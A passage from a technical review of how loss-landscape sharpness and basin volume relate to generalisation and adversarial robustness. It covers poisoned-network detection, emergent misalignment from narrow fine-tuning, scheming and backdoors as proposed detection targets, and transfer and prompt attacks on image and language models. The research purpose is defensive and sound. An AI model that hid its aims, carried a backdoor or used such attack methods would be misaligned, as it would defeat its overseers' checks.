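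A proof that typical solutions of the perceptron are isolated therefore does not automatically extend to such a network. The two sets of results would conflict only if someone showed that, for the same network and data, typical solutions were isolated and generalised poorly while randomly drawn solutions generalised well.

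## Does the region around a set of weights show how well it generalises?

Random draws and the Wang–Landau algorithm describe the fitting weights as a whole. Researchers have also measured the sharpness and volume of the region around a single trained network's weights, to try to tell without test data how well that network generalises.

### Sharpness in thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison of generalisation measures. They trained 2,187 image networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss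 reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not skew the comparison. They compared about 40 measures with the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error.

The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the generalisation gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Measures of sharpness did best overall. One is based on the smallest shift in the weights, relative to the size of each weight, that raises the training error to 10 per cent. It scored 0.48, so it ranked about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. A measure that multiplies together the norms of the layers, taken from a proven bound on test error, scored −0.54, so the networks it rated worse tended to generalise better.

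A training setting can affect both sharpness and generalisation, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that depended only on a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results. The depth measure then fell to 0.11, while the sharpness measure scored 0.52. The sharpness measure's score still varied, from 0.82 for changes in depth to 0.15 for changes in dropout. A version that did not scale the shifts to the size of the weights scored −0.36 for dropout, because dropout made networks both sharper and better at generalising.

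A measure's average performance can also hide settings where it fails completely. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same set and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied larger networks, including transformers, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They scaled each weight's shift to the weight's size, which avoids the rescaling objection. Some of the networks had been fine-tuned, meaning they were trained first on a large general dataset and then on a smaller one.

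| Networks | Number | Link between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Absent or reversed |
| CLIP, an image and text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Absent on ordinary photographs, reversed on sketches and other unusual images |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to compare sentences | 50 | τ of 0.04 at most |
| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Strong among networks with the same data augmentation, but τ of 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
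| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | No strong positive link, and τ of −0.68 in one version |

The two values for the ResNets come from measuring sharpness with and without first bringing the networks' outputs to a common scale. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only networks with at most 1 per cent training error, so poor fit to the training data does not explain the weak results.

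The results suggest that sharpness mainly reflects the learning rate. Higher learning rates led to flatter weights, but whether this coincides with better generalisation depends on the task. A high learning rate often helps a ResNet that starts from random weights. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a high learning rate damages the features that let it handle sketches, which it learned from its much larger pretraining dataset.

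The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data, so it can't be chosen from the weights alone. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a network that computes Σ βᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. For uncorrelated inputs of standard size, and with suitably scaled shifts, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ| and its worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. With coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0), both measures equal 2. With (1, 1, 1, 1), the average-case sharpness is 4 and the worst-case sharpness is 1, so the two measures rank these networks in opposite orders. The average-case measure is the better guide if the true rule uses only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if the rule uses all of them about equally.

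### Sharpness and the complexity of the function

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. When they randomised some of the labels, the networks learned tight, irregular boundaries around individual points, became much sharper and generalised worse. When they kept the labels correct but moved the rings closer together, leaving less room for the boundary, the networks also became sharper, yet all of them classified every test point correctly. A sharp region can therefore mean that the network has memorised its data, or only that the classes lie close together.

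They also trained image networks with and without common aids to generalisation, using ten sets of starting weights for each method. They measured sharpness in three ways. One of the measures, relative flatness, is higher for sharper weights despite its name. It combines the curvature of the loss in the last layer with the size of the weights there, so rescaling the layers does not affect it. The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were:

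| Training method | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (higher means sharper) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 35 |
| With weight decay | 72.1% | 60 |
| With SAM | 79.4% | 75 |
| With data augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| With data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The best networks were about 140 times sharper than the worst. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat regions, made networks sharper by this measure. There were exceptions on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent and slightly reduced sharpness on the other two measures.

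Part of this difference probably comes from the loss function. For two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the network's probability for the correct class. This is 0.09 at p = 0.9 but 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so a very confident network looks flat whatever function it has learned. The plain networks fitted nearly all their training images. Judging from the reported accuracies and gaps, those trained with augmentation and SAM still got about 2 per cent wrong, which leaves much more curvature. The results on the rings are therefore better evidence than the image results that boundaries affect sharpness. The image results mainly show that flatness is an unreliable sign of quality when training methods differ.

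### Poisoned networks and their basins

To compare the volumes around good and bad weights, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, first had to produce bad weights on purpose. They trained networks on the loss

(1 − β) × mean of −log p over the training set + β × mean of −log(1 − p) over a poison set

Here p is again the probability of the correct label. The poison set contains further examples from the same source, and its term is small when the network gets them wrong. The fraction β controls how strongly training pushes the network towards these errors. A network with enough weights can make both terms almost zero.

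On a simple task with two interleaved spirals, Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from points along the path of an ordinary SGD run and found bad minima close to every one. They also trained ResNet18 with and without poisoning on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Both networks fitted all the training images, but the ordinary one reached 97.1 per cent test accuracy and the poisoned one 28.2 per cent.

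They defined a minimum's basin as the nearby weights with a training loss below 0.1. From each minimum, they moved in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1. They then estimated the basin's volume in N dimensions by multiplying the average of rᴺ by the volume of a unit ball. By this estimate, the basins around good minima on SVHN were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones, and intermediate values of β gave intermediate volumes.

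A small difference in radius can produce such a huge ratio between volumes. The ResNet that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 270,000 weights. In that many dimensions, increasing a region's radius by 9 per cent in every direction is enough to make its volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

### The local volume estimator

Scherlis and Belrose refined this method. They call the volume around a given set of weights its local volume, and mostly define the region by the network's behaviour instead of its loss. A point belongs to the region if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original network's outputs and the new ones, over some inputs, stays below 0.01 along the straight line from the original weights. This definition needs no labels. They also measure volume under the distribution of random starting weights, because many real regions would otherwise have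 infinite volume. For example, if a pixel is always black, the weights attached to it can grow without limit and not affect the outputs.

The plain version of the estimator works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction in weight space.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches 0.01.
3. Add up the starting distribution's density along the line out to r, giving more distant points more weight because a region widens with distance. Under a uniform distribution this step reduces to rᴺ.
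4. Average the results over many directions.

The average is correct in principle but hopeless in practice. Take a region shaped like an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, where half the axes have radius 1 and half have radius 10. Its true volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has a small component along every axis, and the short axes determine where it leaves the region:

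1/r² ≈ ½ × 1/1² + ½ × 1/10² = 0.505

The typical distance is therefore about 1.41, so a typical sample gives 1.41 to the power of 1,000, or about 10¹⁴⁸, which is about 350 orders of magnitude too small. The correct average depends on directions that line up unusually well with the long axes, and these are so rare that no feasible number of samples would include one.

Importance sampling corrects this by sampling long directions more often and then adjusting for the oversampling. Scherlis and Belrose multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, which stretches it along the axes where they expect the region to be long. They measure r in the new direction and divide rᴺ by the Nth power of Pu's length. If P matches the ellipsoid exactly, every sample gives the right volume. For large networks, they build P from Adam's running average of squared gradients, which indicates roughly how steep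 the loss is for each weight.

No one knows the true volumes for real networks, but large overestimates are very unlikely. Because the estimate is correct on average and never negative, the chance that it is too large by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. Larger estimates are therefore almost always more accurate. Importance sampling gave clearly larger estimates than the plain method, whose estimates must therefore have been far too low.

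For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of randomly drawing weights in the region around its trained weights as 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. That corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, which is longer than the roughly 1 billion bits needed to store 31 million weights as 32-bit numbers. Either the estimated probability is still much too low, or the trained weights lie so far from typical starting weights that the starting distribution describes them inefficiently.

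### Detecting a poisoned network

Scherlis and Belrose also poisoned a ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million weights, using the method of Huang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than an unpoisoned one when measured on held-out test images rather than the poison set. The difference also appeared on the clean training images, where both networks behave alike, so someone without the poison data or any labels can use local volume to detect a hidden failure to generalise.

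For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the healthy network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think that poisoning at first only slowed learning, and that the network's volume shrank later as it overfitted. The volume around Pythia also fell throughout its training, as the model learned more, so a small volume doesn't by itself show that weights are bad. To recognise the poisoned ConvNeXt, an inspector would need to compare it with a healthy network of the same design at a similar stage of training.

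Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming (a model concealing its real aims), but they did not test it on either. Their poisoned network fails on most new images, whereas a backdoored network works normally until an input contains its trigger.

### The local learning coefficient

A related measure looks at how quickly a region shrinks when the limit on loss becomes stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is at most c above that of a minimum. As c approaches zero, under fairly general conditions,

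V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues introduced it, building on Watanabe's singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian models in which many different weights give the same function.

In a bowl that curves in all N directions, each radius is proportional to √c, so the volume is proportional to c^(N/2) and λ is N/2. Flat directions lower λ. For example, the one-unit network with loss ½(ab − 1)² has two weights, but its loss has a valley along ab = 1. Only the valley's width shrinks with c, so λ is ½ instead of 1. If c becomes 100 times smaller, the area near a point in the valley falls 10-fold, whereas the area of a two-dimensional bowl falls 100-fold. A low λ therefore indicates a simpler solution that puts fewer constraints on the weights.

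Local volume measures V itself at a chosen limit, so it can distinguish regions that have the same local learning coefficient, λ. For example, a bowl with a curvature of 1 in both directions has the same λ as a bowl with a curvature of 100 in both directions, but 100 times the area. Measuring local volume also takes relatively few samples and does not require the weights to be at a minimum, while estimating λ involves a long run of gradient steps with added noise.

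When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit c on divergence, local volume scaled roughly as c^(N/2) for both Pythia and ConvNeXt. Studies of the local learning coefficient have measured smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference either to their use of divergence instead of loss or to the starting distribution, which cuts off flat directions.

The measured exponent could also be an artefact of the estimator. If the divergence rises quadratically, the distance r along any direction that is not perfectly flat is proportional to √c, so rᴺ is proportional to c^(N/2). Random directions are almost never perfectly flat, so the plain estimator would give an exponent of N/2 even if half the dimensions were flat and the true exponent were N/4. The measured exponent is therefore not good evidence that these networks lack flat directions.

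### Smaller regions from more data

The experiments on poisoned networks have a weakness. A poisoned network has to get the poison examples wrong as well as fit the training set, and adding requirements should shrink the region of weights that meets them all. Its volume might be small because there are more requirements rather than because the extra ones are harmful.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) make the missing comparison in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by adding correctly labelled examples. They trained some networks on 60 MNIST digits and others on larger sets, up to the full 60,000, then measured every basin using the loss on the same 60 digits. The networks trained on more data had smaller basins but generalised far better. Test accuracy was 67.5 per cent with 60 digits and 97.7 with the full dataset. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 19.7 to 52.8 per cent with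 more data.

Adding training examples therefore shrinks the basin even when they improve the network, but mislabelled examples shrank it considerably more than the same number of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, adding mislabelled examples equal in number to about 3 per cent of the training set made a noticeable difference.

When Fan and colleagues kept the training data fixed, flatter networks tended to generalise better, as is usually found. Small batches and SAM both gave larger basins and better test accuracy, although the relation was noisy and varied with the task and the amount of data. Basin size is therefore more useful for comparing networks trained on the same examples than for comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

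These results refute the claim that flatter weights always generalise better, but not the volume view, since many small good basins can have more total volume than one large bad one. The image results are also consistent with the idea that training favours large regions. Some weights that fit the 60 digits reach 97.7 per cent accuracy, but training on only those digits does not find them, and their basins are much smaller than the ones it does find.

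This support is weak, however. On the spirals and on arithmetic modulo 97, networks trained on larger datasets sometimes ended in smaller basins than networks trained on still more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that these small basins may be numerous enough to dominate the total volume, but they did not count them. If large basins support the volume view and small ones are also compatible with it, measuring individual basins cannot test it.

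Grokking shows the difference between basin volume and total volume. In modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues found that the basin shrank steadily as the network moved from memorising to generalising. The earlier study of grokking with the molecular method found that, at low training loss, total volume rose with test accuracy. The two studies used different networks and tasks, but their findings are compatible, because each generalising basin could be small while generalising weights as a whole took up more space.

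A measure of total volume can also predict test error when a local measure does not. *Position* examines a well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure that depends on the trained weights and how much noise they tolerate. For ResNet-50, it gave nearly the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different. A bound calculated from the probability that random weights fit the training set ranked the three datasets correctly and came close to the actual errors. But this bound ignores how the network was trained, so it cannot be used to tell which of two networks trained on the same data generalises better.

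### Narrow and broad solutions in language models

The same question matters for the safety of language models. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally would fit the examples too. If weights for such a model exist, something must lead training to the broadly misaligned ones instead.

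Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for these alternatives by fine-tuning one model on one narrow subject with 29 different learning-rate schedules. None produced weights with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that narrow solutions are hard to reach by ordinary training, but it does not show that they are rare, sharp or small in volume. All the runs started from the same model and followed gradients, so they may have explored only a small part of the weights that fit the training data.

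The original model may partly explain how a fine-tuned model generalises. Zhang and colleagues could predict how badly a fine-tuned model would do on particular questions from the original model's internal activity on those questions. The original model therefore contains information about how the narrow training will spread, which measuring the region around the final weights could miss.

Researchers who compare these regions will also need to control the training data closely, because a difference in sharpness or volume between aligned and misaligned weights could come from something as superficial as the length of the responses. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because of the response lengths in the examples used to misalign and realign them. When the lengths matched, further fine-tuning could misalign the models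 again and then realign them, over repeated cycles.

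## Can adversarial weakness be seen in weight space?

A small change to an input can have exactly the same effect inside a network as a small change to the weights. This is a reason to look for adversarial weakness in weight space, even though sharpness and volume do not consistently predict how well a network does on ordinary new inputs.

### Error under attack and adversarial training

Error under attack has a counterpart for training, the loss under attack. It averages the worst loss that a change δ of size at most ε can cause on each of the d training examples:

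L_ε(w) = (1/d) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(w, xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

*Adversarial training* minimises this loss instead of the ordinary one. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' step several times. Each time, it moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Training then updates the weights as usual, using the altered images with their original labels. In most experiments on CIFAR-10, ε is 8/255 of the pixel range.

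Adversarial training overfits badly. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, adversarially trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. At the end, it withstood attacks on 84 per cent of the training images but only 43 per cent of the test images, a gap of 41 percentage points. In ordinary training the gap is below 10 points. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at pass 103 and then fell, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

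### A change to an input as a change to the weights

Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W. Moving the input by δ changes the result from Wx to Wx + Wδ. To get the same result by adding a matrix V to the weights and leaving x alone, V must satisfy Vx = Wδ. The smallest such matrix is

V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

because xᵀx = ‖x‖², so Vx = Wδ. Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖.

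For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, x = (3, 4) and δ = (0.3, 0). Then ‖x‖² is 25, and V has 0.036 and 0.048 in its first row and zeros in its second. With the new first row of weights, (1.036, 0.048), the first output for x is 3.108 + 0.192 = 3.3, the same as under the attack. The length of V is 0.06, which equals the relative change in the input, 0.3/5.

Every small attack corresponds to a small move in weight space, but weights can be quite flat even when a small attack would succeed on every input. Flatness describes the average loss over a dataset when the same weight change applies to every input, whereas an attacker chooses a new δ for each input. A weight change that harms one input may not affect another. For example, the V in the example above has no effect on the input (4, −3), which is at right angles to x. If a weight change raises the loss on one of 50,000 examples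 by 5 and leaves the others alone, the average rises by only 0.0001. Harming 2,500 inputs at once, each in its own way, would take a weight change about 50 times as long as harming one, if the inputs are equally long and at right angles to one another.

Flatness gives some protection against a weaker attacker who must add the same pattern δ to every input. This has the same effect as adding Wδ to the first layer's biases, so if the loss is flat in that direction, the pattern raises the average loss only slightly.

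### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of change. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, looks for weights where the loss under attack stays low even after a harmful shift in the weights. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of images and alter each one with ten steps of PGD.
2. Compute the gradient of the altered batch's loss with respect to the weights, and move uphill to w + v. The change in each layer may be at most γ times the length of that layer's weights.
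3. Compute the gradient for the same altered images at w + v, and take a downhill step.
4. Subtract v, so that only the downhill step remains.

This is essentially SAM applied to attacked images. Each image is altered separately to be the worst case for that example, while v is a single change to the weights that raises the loss across the whole batch. With γ at 0.01, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the end of training rose from 44.4 to 54.7 per cent, and training took about 8 per cent longer. Wu and colleagues also added the method to five existing forms of adversarial training, where the gains under AutoAttack were smaller, between 0.5 and 3.1 percentage points. That comparison used each network's best point in training, so it left out most of the benefit of preventing overfitting.

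Random shifts had to be about 200 times larger than harmful ones to flatten the loss as much, and at that size they made the network hard to train. With harmful shifts, the flattest weights were not the most robust. Raising γ to 0.02 gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test images, but accuracy under attack fell on both. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) confirmed that large shifts reduce robustness and attributed the method's gains mainly to less overfitting.

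### Flatness of the loss under attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness, which Wu and colleagues had judged from plots. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training, then shifted the weights and recorded the rise in the loss under attack. They reran the attack for each shift, because images made to fool the original weights would understate the loss at the new ones. For the average case, they used ten random shifts of up to half the length of each layer's weights. For the worst case, they searched for the most harmful shift of at most 0.075 per cent of that length. Both limits scale with the weights, which answers the rescaling objection.

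The average-case rise correlated at 0.85 with the loss under attack on test images, and the worst-case rise at 0.54. The table gives averages for three groups of training methods, sorted by their final test error under attack.

| Group | Test error under attack | Training error under attack | Average-case rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss | Test error under attack with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
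| Most robust | 54.3% | 36.3% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 53.6% |
| Middle | 58.7% | 29.5% | 0.69 | 2.9 | 56.0% |
| Least robust | 61.0% | 9.9% | 1.21 | 4.67 | 54.4% |

The last column suggests that flatness reflected how long a method had overfitted more than how robust it could make a network. When training stopped at its best point, the sharpest group did almost as well as the flattest and better than the middle one. Stopping early also gave flatter weights, which is consistent with the correlation. Entropy-SGD was one exception to the correlation. It gave the flattest weights in the comparison, with a rise of 0.28, but its error under attack was 58.6 per cent.

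Another limitation is that this flatness is measured on a loss that already includes the attack. Stutz and colleagues warn that the flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track robustness, and they found no correlation between robustness and the largest curvature. Anyone using their measure would first have to attack the network, and could then measure robustness directly by counting its mistakes.

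More recent work has found similar patterns without settling whether flatness is the cause. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) links a training method's higher accuracy under attack to a flatter loss, but relies on plots, which Stutz and colleagues had found to be an unclear guide. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) found that decentralised training tends to give flatter networks when attacks are mild, and raises the question of whether flatter networks are always more robust.

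### Attacked inputs in flat regions

Sharpness can also be measured at a single input, as how much the loss on that input changes when the weights move. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tracked this sharpness while the PGD attack altered images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In four kinds of image network trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The attacked images ended up in flat regions where the network confidently misclassified them.

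The formula for sharpness explains why. Let φ be the activity of the last hidden layer, w the weights that turn it into outputs, and pⱼ the probability that the network gives to class j. For the cross-entropy loss on one input, the measure that Walter and colleagues use is

κ = ‖w‖² × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × Σᵢ φᵢ²

The middle factor makes confident networks look flat. It does not depend on the correct label, so it shrinks as confidence grows, whether the network is right or wrong. An attack that pushes an image across the boundary between two classes therefore passes through a sharp region, where the network is undecided, and into a flat region on the other side.

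Adversarial training moved these flat regions further away. Networks trained against changes of up to 3/255 behaved much like ordinary ones, except that sharpness peaked later in the attack. Those trained against the largest changes stayed in sharp regions during a 20-step attack, and most reached flat ones only under a stronger attack. In three language models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco), attacks on the prompt text rarely reached a truly flat region. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the attacks, which have to replace whole pieces of text and cannot make the smooth changes that are possible with pixels.

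In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), the same group worked out what flatness does guarantee. They rewrote a change in φ as a change in w, much as in the first-layer example, and bounded the rise in the loss when an input moves by at most δ:

rise in loss ≤ (L²δ²/2r²)κ + (kmL⁶/24r³)δ³

Here L is the fastest rate at which φ can change as the input moves, r is the smallest length of φ, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features in φ. The bound assumes that training has brought the gradient on the example to zero. This is a reasonable approximation for a training image that the network fits confidently, but it may be a poor one for a new image.

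Flatness controls only the first term. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and δ = 0.1, the second term is about 0.2 if L is 1 but more than 200,000 if L is 10, so the bound is useful only for very small changes or very smooth networks. Walter and colleagues do not present it as a tight guarantee. They conclude that flatness gives robustness close to an input but not further away.

They tested this by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s, which makes the network more confident and, for large s, flatter. In a ResNet-18, larger factors greatly reduced the rise in loss under a very weak attack. At s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then rose sharply. If the unscaled output for the correct class is 0.1 above its rival's just before the decision boundary and 0.1 below it just after, the logistic loss rises from 0.64 to 0.74 at s = 1 and from 0.007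 to 5.0 at s = 50.

However, multiplying all the outputs by a positive number never changes which is largest. If any output biases are scaled too, the network makes the same mistakes at every s, so its error under attack stays the same while its sharpness varies greatly. This is strong evidence against judging adversarial weakness by sharpness alone. Walter and colleagues suggest that a better measure would separate the classifier's confidence from the sensitivity of the features it receives.

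Flatness near a model's current weights may be enough to protect it against changes to those weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuning tends to keep the weights inside the basin of the original solution, where flatness preserves the model's abilities. But an attacker who changes the inputs can search far more widely.

### Wide regions make better attacks

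Wide regions can also help the attacker. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights may build adversarial examples against a substitute network and hope they transfer to the target. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) improved such substitutes by moving them to a wider region of weight space. They took a trained ResNet-50, continued training it for 5 to 10 passes with a high, constant learning rate, and saved its weights four times per pass. Each step of the attack then followed the gradient of a different saved network.

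The attack used 2,000 ImageNet pictures that every target network had classified correctly. The share that fooled another ResNet-50 rose from 45.3 to 95.4 per cent. The share also rose for networks of other designs, from 16.6 to 67.8 per cent for VGG19 and from 5.3 to 25.3 per cent for Inception v3. The average of the saved weights lay in a much flatter region than the original network, where the largest curvature was 30 for the average and 558 for the original.

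Gubri and colleagues propose that the losses of the substitute and the target have similar shapes but are slightly shifted relative to each other. An adversarial example on a narrow peak of the substitute's loss may therefore miss the target's peak, while one on a broad, flat peak will still be near the top of the target's. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) supports this with an attack that searches input space directly for flat peaks and transfers better than the methods it was compared with.

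Flatness explains only part of the gain. When attacks used the averaged weights alone, 84.9 per cent of the pictures fooled the other ResNet-50, about ten points fewer than with the full collection. A single saved network was not enough to produce the gain, even though it was flatter than the original. The directions in which the saved weights differed also mattered. When Gubri and colleagues added the differences from one training run to the averaged weights of an independent run, attacks transferred 8.6 points better on average than with random differences. These results concern how useful a substitute is to an attacker, and they don't show that networks in wide regions are themselves easier or harder to fool.

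### Fragile features in the data

If independently trained networks share weaknesses, the cause may be the data they all learn from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the correct class but that tiny changes to the image can reverse. Training rewards networks for using any predictive pattern, so they learn to use these too.

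Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function g(x) that gives a number for each input. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes each input to make y·g(x) as small as possible. A *fragile feature*, which they call non-robust, is useful but not robustly useful.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which such features can make a network both accurate and adversarially weak. One robust feature equals the label with probability p. Many fragile features each equal the label times a small number η, plus noise with standard deviation 1. Suppose p is 0.9, η is 0.1 and there are 400 fragile features. Their sum averages 40 times the label with a standard deviation of 20, so its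 sign is right 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the robust feature. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label, the average becomes −40 times the label and the sum's accuracy falls to 2.3 per cent. The same shift cannot change the sign of the robust feature.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features by slightly altering CIFAR-10 pictures so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled each picture with that wrong class and trained a new network on them. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. Yet when the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network was 63.3 per cent accurate on the original, correctly labelled test set, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained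 real information about the classes.

A small part of that accuracy could have come from traces of robust features. A stricter version of the experiment ruled this out by always replacing a given class's label with the same wrong label, so that robust features were consistently associated with the wrong class. The new network still reached 43.7 per cent accuracy.

Another experiment removed the fragile features instead. For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training picture. A network trained normally on the adjusted pictures had good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures. When they made the adjustments using an ordinary network's responses, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack.

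This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data rely on similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that the ones that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. They allow that adversarial weakness can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that one cause is the way networks pack many features into fewer units.

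### Sharpness-aware training as a test

If adversarial weakness comes from sharp weights, flattening them should reduce it even when the data stay the same. If it comes from fragile features, changing the data should reduce it under the same training method, and the network should lose some ordinary accuracy without those features. Ilyas and colleagues' results with adjusted pictures confirm the prediction about data. SAM tests the prediction about flatness because it flattens the weights without altering any input.

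Zhang and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary and adversarial training, using AutoAttack with changes of total length up to 32/255:

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit on each pixel | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit on total length | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved accuracy under attack by 22 points without any loss of ordinary accuracy, so flattening helps. But the attack was small. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, roughly 14 times the limit on this attack. Even against this attack, the SAM network misclassified three quarters of the images.

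Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM, like adversarial training, leads a network to rely more on robust features. In their model, adversarial training with changes of size ε to the inputs multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by η/(η − ε), while SAM with changes of size ε to the weights multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by less than 0.2 per cent. The model gets the direction of the effect right, but an effect this small is unlikely to explain a gain of 22 points.

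*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tested the explanation on real networks. It distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit features of the data from "bugs", which do not. A ResNet-50 trained with SAM on CIFAR-10 had notably fewer bugs than one trained with SGD. But the smallest change that could introduce the features of another class was about the same size as for ordinary networks, and differed from the size for adversarially trained ones. SAM seems to smooth the boundary between classes without making the network rely less on fragile features. This would also explain why SAM does not reduce ordinary accuracy, whereas adversarial training lowered it by 12 to 18 points in the comparison above.

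Both accounts therefore seem partly right. Sharpness contributes to some of the weakness, and flatter weights can remove that part, but much of the rest comes from features that help the network generalise. Measuring the sharpness of the networks trained on the two sets of adjusted pictures would be a useful further test. If the robust network were no flatter than the other, sharpness could hardly explain the difference in weakness.

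Protection against random damage differs from adversarial robustness because no opponent chooses the damage. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) reports that existing sharpness-aware methods gave only limited protection against common image corruptions in networks with most of their weights removed. Adapting the size of SAM's shift to the share of weights removed improved protection when that share was 80 to 90 per cent.

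Error under attack depends on how large a change to the input the attacker or tester allows, so it would be hard to predict even from a perfect measure of sharpness. In the model with 400 fragile features, the classifier that adds them up is right 84 per cent of the time if an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.05, and 2.3 per cent of the time if the limit is 0.2. The classifier's weights and the flatness of its ordinary loss are the same in both cases.

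## Are good, bad and backdoored weights separated in weight space?

Sharpness and local volume describe the surroundings of one set of weights, but whether good, bad and backdoored weights are separated depends on where they lie relative to one another. Researchers have studied this by looking for low-loss paths between trained networks and by training classifiers to predict a network's properties from its weights.

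### Barriers on a straight line

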